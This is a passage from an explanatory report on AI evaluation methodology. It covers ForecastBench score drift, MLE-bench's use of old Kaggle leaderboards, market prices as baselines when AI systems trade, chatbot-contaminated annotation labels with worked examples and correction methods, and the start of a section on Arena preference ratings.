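This drift can't have produced Cassi's lead on market questions, because everyone's score on a given day uses the same C. In August, Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220 gave it an index of 76.6, one point above the superforecasters. With April's C, the same adjusted scores would still have put Cassi ahead, 81.5 to 80.3.

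Comparing scores from different dates can be misleading. In April, the best AI system scored 75.8 and trailed the superforecasters by 4.5 points. But its score was higher than the superforecasters' August score of 75.6, so comparing those two numbers would wrongly suggest that AI was already ahead in April.

The percentage gap changes too. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. If both adjusted scores had stayed the same until August, that figure would have dropped to 33%, because C, which is added to both errors, was larger by then.

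A leaderboard could avoid this by publishing the adjusted score, as Dominus recommends, or by using one value of C for every date. Even then, the human score could change, because some of the superforecasters' longer-range questions have yet to resolve.

The new scale also changed the estimate of when AI would match the superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in AI performance in a straight line and got March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the index. The dates differ, even though they come from the same forecasts, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Both dates were well after the July 2026 announcement.

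They also claimed at first that the index was a proper score, but corrected this on 5 March after a reader questioned it. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58 if they report 70% and 70 if they report 100%. Murphy notes that this incentive to exaggerate disappears as the number of questions grows, so it matters little for a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

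### Old Kaggle leaderboards as a baseline for AI agents

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, compares AI agents with past human results in machine-learning engineering rather than forecasting. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. An agent receives the description and data from an old competition and submits its predictions. MLE-bench scores them and checks where that score would have placed on the competition's final leaderboard.

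The main result is the share of competitions in which an agent would have won a medal. Kaggle's medal cutoffs depend on the number of teams. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% when at least 1,000 teams take part, but only in the top 40% when fewer than 250 do. In OpenAI's original tests, the best agent, which ran on o1-preview, reached at least bronze level in 16.9% of the competitions.

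On Kaggle, a medal is a relative score. MLE-bench turns it into a fixed reference by using a leaderboard that has closed. Suppose 1,000 teams entered a competition and the 100th-best team, the last to win a medal, had a model that was 85% accurate. Any agent that reaches 86% now gets a medal, however many other agents do the same. If 1,000 such agents had entered the original competition, about 1,100 entrants at or above 85% would have competed for 200 medals, and most of the agents would have won no medal.

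Because agents face nearly the same task as the original teams, MLE-bench doesn't need a difficulty adjustment like ForecastBench's. However, Kaggle usually keeps the answers to its test data secret, so OpenAI had to make new test sets for many competitions from the published training data. A small difference in difficulty between the new and original test sets could move an agent across a medal threshold where many teams had almost identical scores.

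A bigger concern is that the competitions are public. Winning teams often explain their methods online, and an agent's underlying model may have been trained on those explanations. Techniques have also improved, so an agent may win a medal in an old competition with a ready-made model that nobody had at the time but that people could also use today. The comparison can also disadvantage agents, which normally get a day for a task on which human teams may have spent months.

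MLE-bench can show whether one agent is better than another on the same tasks, and whether an agent's work meets the standard of a particular past competition. To show that agents beat today's Kaggle competitors, evaluators would need to have people attempt the same tasks with today's tools. To find out how much prior exposure to a competition helps an agent, they could compare its results on old competitions with its results on ones that closed after its training data ended.

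A human snapshot keeps AI use that begins after the measurement date out of the baseline. It can't make later questions equivalent to the original ones, stop developers from preparing for a published format, or account for what people have learned since. For ForecastBench, the July evidence supports the claim that the best AI systems of mid-2026 were about as accurate as the median of a group of superforecasters in July 2024, after a statistical adjustment for different questions. No one will know whether those systems match superforecasters working with the tools of late 2026 until someone tests both on the same questions.

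## Using a market price as the reference when AI systems trade

ForecastBench uses market prices to measure how hard its questions are, and other evaluators use a price as the baseline. A price has advantages over forecasts collected from people at one time, because it keeps changing as traders learn more and nobody has to recruit a panel. But AI systems can trade on prediction markets, so the price may already reflect the forecasts of the systems an evaluator wants to compare with people.

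### How a price comes to stand for the crowd

On Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, a "yes" share pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At 60 cents, someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents per share by buying, and someone who thinks it is 50% likely expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, and observers read that price as the crowd's probability. In 2024, Karger and colleagues called the forecasts on such sites "an aggregate of human forecasts".

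*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes prediction markets from prediction polls, which ask people for probabilities and combine the answers. Metaculus's community prediction is a poll, so a forecaster can't gain influence by spending more. In a market, a $10,000 bet normally moves the price more than a $10 bet, and people who don't trade have no influence on it.

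Trading is also concentrated. The largest 1% of Polymarket wallets account for 79% of the money traded, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). (A wallet is an account. One person may use several, and several people may share one.) *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that on Kalshi, the other large market, people with more than 100 trades produced 93% of the volume on the 2024 US election, and men produced 97%. So even without AI, a price isn't an average of the public or of everyone who trades.

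### A price made of two views

Suppose that people think an event is 60% likely, AI systems think it is 80% likely, and the price is a weighted average of the two:

price = (1 − w) × human view + w × AI view.

Here w is the AI share of the weight behind the price. If the event happens, the AI forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, whatever w is.

| AI share, w | Price | Price's Brier score | AI's advantage over the price | Advantage of a person who says 60% |
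|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 0.048 | 0.008 | −0.11 |

The AI's advantage almost disappears although its forecast is the same. The person who says 60% hasn't changed their forecast either, but has gone from matching the market to trailing it badly. An evaluator who tracked only the AI's advantage over several years might wrongly conclude that people had caught up.

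If the event had not happened, the AI would have done worse than the price, by 0.28 at w = 0 and by 0.03 at w = 0.9. The AI should be judged on its average over many such events. If 80% of them happen, the AI's forecast is right, and its average advantage over the price falls from 0.04 with no AI traders (w = 0) to 0.01 at w = 0.5 and 0.0004 at w = 0.9.

If the events happen 70% of the time, people and the AI are each off by ten points, in opposite directions, so the AI ties with a price set only by people. But when the price weights both forecasts equally (w = 0.5), it is exactly right, and the AI loses to it by 0.01 on average. A system can therefore lose to the market even when it is as accurate as people.

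### What the model leaves out

Real markets don't average opinions in fixed proportions. Some use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price it calculates from earlier purchases. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the classic formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, whose parameter b sets how much money it takes to move the price. If b is $100, moving a yes/no price from 60% to 80% costs 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about $69. A single AI system could therefore set the price at 80% with that much money, and w would be 1 until someone traded against it.

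If the event happened, that system would make a profit of 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or about $29. The rule pays traders in proportion to how much they improve the price's log score, which is why the price can work as a forecast.

Polymarket began with an automated market maker but now uses an order book, as Kalshi does. An order book lists traders' offers to buy and sell, so the cost of moving the price depends on how much other traders have offered. AI systems' share of trading can differ between markets and from hour to hour.

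The model also treats the human view as independent, although traders can see the price and may consult chatbots. And it gives all AI systems one opinion, which may be roughly right when they run on similar models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on a small language model traded with one another in a simulated market. The agents were all correct or all wrong on a question much more often than if their errors had been independent.

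### How much of the trading is AI?

Many of the published figures for AI agents' share of trading come from companies that sell services to traders. Noda (2026), in *The Great Prediction War*, a post on a blockchain vendor's site, put AI agents at over 30% of all trades in January 2026. Two weeks later, Noda (2026) put them at over 30% of trading volume. AI agents' share of trades and their share of volume can differ by more than a factor of two.

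Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) shows that difference. Bitquery is also a data vendor, but it explains how it counted. It examined 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. It classed a wallet as machine-run if, in any month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 0.5% of wallets met this test, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money. The true share of automated trading is probably higher, because the test misses programs that trade slowly or take breaks.

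These figures measure automation, not AI forecasting. Machine-run wallets accounted for 55% of the money traded in the last 15 minutes before a market settled, but only 16% of the money traded more than a week before. The overall figure of 28% is therefore a poor estimate for the longer-range questions usually used in forecasting evaluations.

Much of the automated trading doesn't depend on a forecast of the event. If "yes" costs 55 cents and "no" costs 42, a program can buy both for 97 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, cites an academic estimate that such arbitrage earned traders about $40 million on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. Other bots monitor cryptocurrency exchanges and trade when Polymarket's short-term Bitcoin prices lag those exchanges. These programs keep prices consistent and up to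 date, but an arbitrage bot adds little to w even if it accounts for a large share of the volume.

Evidence about systems that do forecast is thin. In early 2026, *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave language models real money to trade with, and they lost 16% to 31% of it on Kalshi and about 1% on Polymarket. By contrast, a start-up founder told Astral Codex Ten in July that the company's AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder said the system had since taken all the easy money and rivals with similar AIs were arriving. If so, AI forecasts are entering Kalshi's prices, as the mixture model assumes. But the founder was describing the company's own success, and the account doesn't show how much such systems trade overall.

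Academic and exchange data don't measure w. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that Kalshi's public trade records have no user identifiers, so outsiders can't repeat Bitquery's test there. Polymarket's records do identify wallets, but its reported volume is unreliable. Beyoud (2025) reports an estimate by Columbia University researchers that 25% of trading on Polymarket over three years was artificial, with users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts. An evaluator shouldn't substitute a share of volume for w.

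### ForecastBench entries against the price

The best evidence on how AI forecasters compare with market prices is Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench data up to 11 August 2026. It tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the chance that some of so many entries would beat the market by luck.

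Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) beat the market on a test that was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Dominus considers this fair because other people had singled out those two beforehand. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who are the benchmark's long-standing human baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it had ranked high on market questions, so its good score was the reason for testing it.

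ForecastBench's documents support most of Dominus's description, but "the market price" can mean two things. Bastani and colleagues explain that the price forecasters see is typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Dominus found in the benchmark's code that ForecastBench scores forecasts against the price on the due date. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 over 3,175 questions, compared with 0.0843 for the older one.

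Dominus writes that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, but the test compared them with a later price. An entry that exactly copied the price it was given would also have done worse than the later one. The number of entries that did significantly worse than the price they were given is therefore probably lower than 442.

Dominus also calculated that copying the older price every time would have scored 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, 4.7 points below the superforecasters and 5.7 below Cassi's system. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that.

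ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Over 30 runs, including the price raised their scores by a median of about 16 points. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. They would have scored higher still by submitting the price unchanged.

A strong model may gain much less from seeing the price. In the 2024 results of Karger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on market questions was 0.107 with the price and 0.133 without it, a difference of about four index points. The scoring also favored copying the price, because the researchers scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the crowd's latest forecast instead of the outcome.

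GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of copying. It submitted the exact market price from its prompt on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. The 0.994 correlation that Bastani and colleagues found between its forecasts and those prices is weaker evidence than it looks, because market prices range from almost 0% to almost 100%. If their standard deviation is 35 points, a forecaster can typically be four points away from the price and still reach 0.994. GPT-4.5 outperformed several newer models on market questions, which Bastani and colleagues attribute to copying.

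Some anonymous entries look similar to the market price. One was within half a point of it on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions have prices close to 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree with the market anyway. Dominus therefore treats such figures as evidence that the entries resemble the market, not that they copy it.

### What a comparison with the market measures

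A market price is a useful reference because it is hard to beat. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models' forecasts with prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, on the date each model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. An evaluator can also record the price for the same question when a system answers it, and so doesn't have to rely on a panel's ageing forecasts or estimate how hard the question is.

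A market price works as a reference only where enough informed people trade. In Asterisk (2026), the head of an AI forecasting company analyzed Kalshi and Polymarket and found that about 90% of Kalshi's volume was sports betting, and that heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 in trading, and the price in one implied a 3% chance of a rise in German cases, which happened a week later.

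A benchmark's "market price" may come from a site where no money is at stake. Of the four sites that supply ForecastBench's market questions, only Polymarket uses real money, so evidence about its bots is of little use for judging the other three.

The main objection to market references is that they measure whether a forecaster adds information to the market price. That is useful to a trader, but it doesn't show whether AI matches people, especially if AI has helped to set the price. In the *Financial Times* test that Good Judgment cited, the AI system that tied with the market said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so the tie is weak evidence of how well it would forecast without them.

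Evaluators can measure how much information a forecaster adds to the market price. They fit a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then add the forecaster's predictions and see how much the fit improves. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by a group that develops forecasting systems, did this for 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Adding a language model's forecast improved the log score by about 0.001, while adding a superforecaster's improved it by about 0.09, roughly the gain from raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 60% to 66%.

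The human figure rests on only 23 superforecasters from the 2024 round. The preprint's near-zero result applies to models that ForecastBench ran with standard prompts, and may not hold for the best custom systems. The preprint found slightly better results for outside entries that did research with tools, though it calls this signal fragile.

A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can also improve on the price when the two are combined. In heavily traded markets, *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than the price, but a combination that gave the AI forecast about a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone.

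The preprint also points out that when forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's Brier score doesn't change their ranking, because it lowers every score by the same amount. At every value of w in the mixture example, the AI is 0.12 ahead of a person who says 60%. AI traders can change whether a forecaster beats the market, but not which of two forecasters is ahead. Supporting a claim that AI matches people therefore requires people's forecasts on the same questions, and the market price can't replace them.

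### What to record with a market reference

The evaluator should record the date and time of the price, and whether it is the last trade or the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. On ForecastBench, the market price on the due date scores about 1.3 index points higher than the price ten days earlier. A system could gain those points by looking up the current price, without doing any forecasting. That gain is larger than the one-point lead Cassi's system had over the superforecasters in August.

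The record should also state which forecasters, human and AI, saw the price. A system that can search the web may find the price, or a news story that quotes it, even if the prompt leaves it out. The evaluator can block market sites and log the pages the system opens. If the system or its developer trades in the market, the evaluator should use a price from before those trades, since otherwise the system is partly being compared with itself.

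The evaluator should publish each forecaster's score alongside the score for copying the market price on the same questions, and recalculate the price-copying score whenever the results are updated. The score for copying the due-date price fell from 76.3 in April 2026 to 72.3 in August because of the same drift that lowered the superforecasters' published score. If the evaluator also wants to make a claim about people, it should have a verified human panel forecast the same questions before seeing the price.

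## Keeping labels and agreement figures meaningful when annotators use AI

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but no event settles whether a comment is abusive or a summary is faithful. Evaluators therefore use the answers of annotators, people who label items by hand, as the standard. If the annotators consult a chatbot, that standard partly consists of the chatbot's answers.

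Several annotators usually label each item, and the majority's answer becomes the gold label, which evaluators treat as correct when they score a model. The rate of agreement between annotators serves as a quality check, because people who independently give the same answer are probably responding to something in the item. Some benchmarks also report how often a single annotator matches the majority, and call this "human performance".

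Two people who answer yes/no questions at random will agree half the time, so researchers usually correct agreement for chance. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers.

### Five annotators and one chatbot

Suppose five people label yes/no items. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of the five are:

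10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94%.

Now suppose three of the five paste answers from one model, which is right 90% of the time. Five annotators form ten pairs. The three pairs in which both people paste always agree. In six pairs, one person pastes and the other doesn't, and these agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The last pair still agrees 68% of the time. The average is

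(3 × 100% + 6 × 74% + 1 × 68%) / 10 = 81%.

Three identical answers always outvote the other two, so every gold label is the model's answer, and only 90% of the labels are right. If the evaluator then tests the same model against these labels, the model scores 100%.

| | Five independent people | Three paste from one model | Three paste from three models with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
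| Average agreement between pairs | 68% | 81% | 76% |
| Gold labels that are right | 94% | 90% | 98% |
| Average annotator's match with the majority | 81% | 90% | 86% |
| Score of a pasted model that is 90% accurate | 85% (not pasted) | 100% | 90% |

Agreement has risen while the labels have become worse. If half the items are truly "yes", the chance-corrected figure rises too, from 0.36 to 0.62. An evaluator who still believed the five annotators were independent and equally accurate would infer from 81% agreement that each was right about 89% of the time and their majority 99% of the time.

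These labels also distort other models' scores. A better model that is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would score only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% against them and rank below the model people copied. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company, and understated that of stronger ones.

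Labels can favour the copied model even when people copy it less often. Suppose each of the five people independently pastes that model's answer on a random 30% of items. The majority label is still right 94% of the time, because the model's higher accuracy makes up for the lost independence. But the model scores 92% against these labels, while an equally accurate model that nobody copied scores 85%.

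*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, which moved the distribution of labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored models against these assisted labels instead of labels from unassisted people, the F1 score for some labels rose by as much as 0.56. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

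### How often do different models make the same mistake?

The right-hand column of the table shows that AI use can improve labels if the models' mistakes are independent. The harm therefore depends on how often real models are wrong together. Kim and colleagues found that two wrong models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that this is common, and several studies from 2026 support that conclusion.

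Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula used earlier for forecasters, nine such models provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

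The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, and even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. In Kohli's simulation of nine independent models with the same individual error patterns, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Across this and two similar datasets, Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, so people also share mistakes, but less than the models do.

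Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable minority readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

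Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen is a small number, and a wrong entry in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

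The models' confidence may not help identify these shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models were often confident when they chose the same wrong answer to a graduate-level science question. But this was an exploratory test on 46 questions, and not all comparisons were statistically significant.

Would it help if annotators used chatbots from different companies? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that suggests the benefit is small. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, then

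P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of items if their errors were independent. They would both be wrong on 4.2% of items if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and on 3.3% if the correlation were 0.26. Cutting both error rates to 8% while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would help about as much as lowering the correlation to 0.26.

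Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them, but with a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families. Similarly, in Kohli's results, the three pairs of models whose errors were most alike all came from different developers.

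Similar outputs are also a problem when there is no single right answer. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation is artificial, as in Spiro's forecasting data, because both differences use the same human rating. They also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers on creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

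Crowd workers' summaries show the same tendency. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports a homogeneity score of 45.6% for summaries that its classifier attributed to AI and 27.1% for the rest. The classifier probably exaggerates this difference, because it selects summaries that resemble ChatGPT's and therefore each other.

### Relabelling a sample with a verified human panel

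The most direct remedy is to have a verified human panel relabel a random sample of items, and a few hundred are often enough. If a model matches the panel on 85% of 200 items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% to 90%.

This assumes that supervision keeps AI out, that the panel is competent, and that the sample represents the items the evaluator cares about. Panel members should work separately and answer before they see any AI output. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelling speakers' attributes from text saw the model's answers only after making their own judgments. The model caught some cases that people had missed, such as a complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which implied that the speaker was vegetarian. An evaluator can keep both sets of answers, using the first to measure how people perform unaided and the revised ones as gold labels.

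Relabelling only suspicious items saves money. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a paper on identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence, describes a procedure in which models help to select doubtful labels and people then judge them independently under a two-out-of-three rule fixed in advance. Correcting gold labels matters when the best systems score within a point of each other, because a few percent of wrong labels can then decide their ranking.

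But this method fails when the labels are copies of the model's answers. In the example where three people paste those answers, the model agrees with every gold label, so it would flag nothing, even though 10% of the labels are wrong. A different model would miss the mistakes it shares with the first. The evaluator should also relabel a random sample of unflagged items, which the word-sense project suggests as an extension.

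Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that needs no gold labels. The evaluator asks about a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". Anyone who accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share at least six errors. The true number could be much higher, because the check misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

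### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

A panel of a few hundred items leaves a wide margin of error. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, narrows it by adding a large number of AI labels and using the human ones to correct their bias. To estimate an average, the evaluator needs AI labels for all items and human labels for a random sample of them:

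corrected average = average AI label on the N items without human labels − average of (AI label − human label) on the n items with both.

The 95% confidence interval is the corrected average plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (AI label − human label) / n + variance of AI labels / N).

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of a website's comments is abusive. A model labels 30% of 10,000 comments as abusive. On another 500, chosen at random, the model labels 31% as abusive and a verified panel labels 25%. The model overstates abuse by six percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%.

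The margin of error depends on how often the model and the panel disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the 500 comments, the margin is ±2.9 points, compared with ±3.8 for the panel's labels alone. The evaluator would need nearly 880 human labels to get the same precision without the model.

If they disagree on 25% of the comments, the margin grows to ±4.4 points, which is wider than with the human labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying every AI label by a weight λ, where λ = 1 gives the original method and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI labels are biased, and that a suitable choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for calculating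 how many human labels a study needs.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method's assumptions. The items with human labels must come from the same population as the rest. If people skip the hardest comments, for example, the correction won't apply to those. The model must also be independent of the human labels used for the correction. If the evaluator tuned the model on those labels, the model's errors look smaller than they are and the confidence interval is too narrow. Finally, the model needs the same input information for every item.

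The method makes no assumption about how accurate the unverified labels are, so they don't have to come directly from a model. An evaluator with 10,000 crowd labels, an unknown share of them made with AI, can treat the whole set as the "AI labels" and use a verified panel to correct the average. The individual labels stay uncorrected because the evaluator still won't know which ones are wrong.

It also can't recover information that the crowd labels don't contain. Suppose the evaluator wants to know the accuracy of the model that three of the five annotators copied. The crowd labels match the model's output on every item, so they put its accuracy at 100%. If a verified panel of five independent people puts it at 85%, the corrected estimate is 100% − 15% = 85%, and the 10,000 crowd labels have added no precision.

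The model's true accuracy is 90%, but it scores 85% because the panel's majority is wrong on 6% of items and the method treats the panel's labels as the truth. Another unaided person who is right 80% of the time would score 77% against the same panel. The model's 85% should therefore be compared with that 77%, which is measured in the same way, rather than with 100%.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the model supplying the cheap labels is no more capable than the model being tested, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluator testing the best available models should therefore expect to keep paying for human labels.

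### Testing whether a model may replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether an evaluator can use a model in place of another human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

The evaluator sets one annotator aside and, for each item, counts how many of the others agree with that person and how many agree with the model. The evaluator then calculates the share of items on which at least as many agree with the model as with the person, and the share on which at least as many agree with the person as with the model.

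The model "beats" that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin ε. The margin allows for the model being cheaper, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The evaluator repeats the comparison for every annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

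The test assumes that the human annotators are competent and that their answers are their own. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and the evaluator tests it on 100 items against the five independent people, who are right 80% of the time. On average, the model does at least as well as the person set aside on 80% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 88%. This eight-point gap is too close to the ten-point margin for a significant result, so the model would usually fail.

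If three of the five annotators had pasted that model's answers, the model would do at least as well as everyone on every item. The two people who worked alone would do as well as the model on only 62% of items, so it would beat them easily. It would tie with the other three, and the margin would turn those ties into wins. The model would pass against all five, although it is less accurate than any of them would be unaided. This follows from Calderon and colleagues' theorem that a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score.

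*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), the newer version of the test, is for datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people, it may fall no lower than 0.56 with the model included.

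Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each, they passed in 95, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results varied greatly by task. Every model passed on one dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness where people agreed very strongly.

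One image dataset had independent gold labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when human labels are sound.

In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the model replaced a person. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that using the model is better than recruiting another annotator. That is reasonable if the human labels are independent, but agreement would also rise if some annotators had already copied a similar model. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the model limits every test based on human labels. When they simulated such a bias, worse models still passed less than 5% of the time, but a shared bias is milder than copying.

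The test is also unreliable when human agreement is very low. In their simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or above. Copying can push a dataset over that threshold by making annotators agree more. Evaluators should therefore run either test on labels from a verified panel.

### Facts and opinions need different rules

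AI help can improve labels on factual tasks, and Velutharambath and colleagues consider it less of a concern there than in studies of human judgment. But when most annotators copy one model, its answers decide the majority vote, so the labels improve only if the model is more accurate than the group would have been without it. In the five-person example, the model would have to be right more than 94% of the time, even though each person alone is right only 80% of the time. A very accurate model may meet that standard, and an evaluator who only wants correct labels could then use it openly. Those labels would still be unsuitable for testing that model, because it would score 100% against its own answers.

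When the aim is to record what people think, there may be no correct answer. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't. If four in ten respondents paste in a chatbot's answer that the joke is offensive, the share of responses calling it offensive will be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 100% = 76%. The majority label stays the same, and agreement between pairs of respondents rises from 52% to 64%. But the recorded minority shrinks from 40% to 24%, so a model that reflected people's real opinions would look wrong when compared with the survey.

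*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* suggests that researchers ask whether they want to know what people think or do, and whether variety in their answers matters. AI use does the most damage when both answers are yes. In these cases the evaluator should report the full distribution of answers from a verified panel, because a majority label would hide disagreement even if every annotator worked without AI.

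The ordinary replacement tests don't suit such tasks either. In Omar and colleagues' simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, even though it ignored the smaller one. If the evaluator knows which group each annotator belongs to, they propose requiring the model to pass separately in each group. Otherwise, they propose a stricter version of the test that rejects a model for raising agreement too much as well as for lowering it. Both methods need enough independent human labels to show how much people disagree, and neither can recover the opinions of annotators who submitted a chatbot's answer instead of their own.

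## Rating models by preference when some raters are AI

Public votes on chatbots' responses are also opinions with no correct answer, but evaluators turn them into ratings that look precise. The best-known ratings come from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

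People judge the models in a preference ranking, whereas in a forecasting tournament they compete. When some raters use AI, the ranking therefore shows which models some mixture of people and AI prefers, rather than which models people prefer.

### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI system a single rating and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess,

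P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. If A wins a fraction p of its votes against B, A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points.

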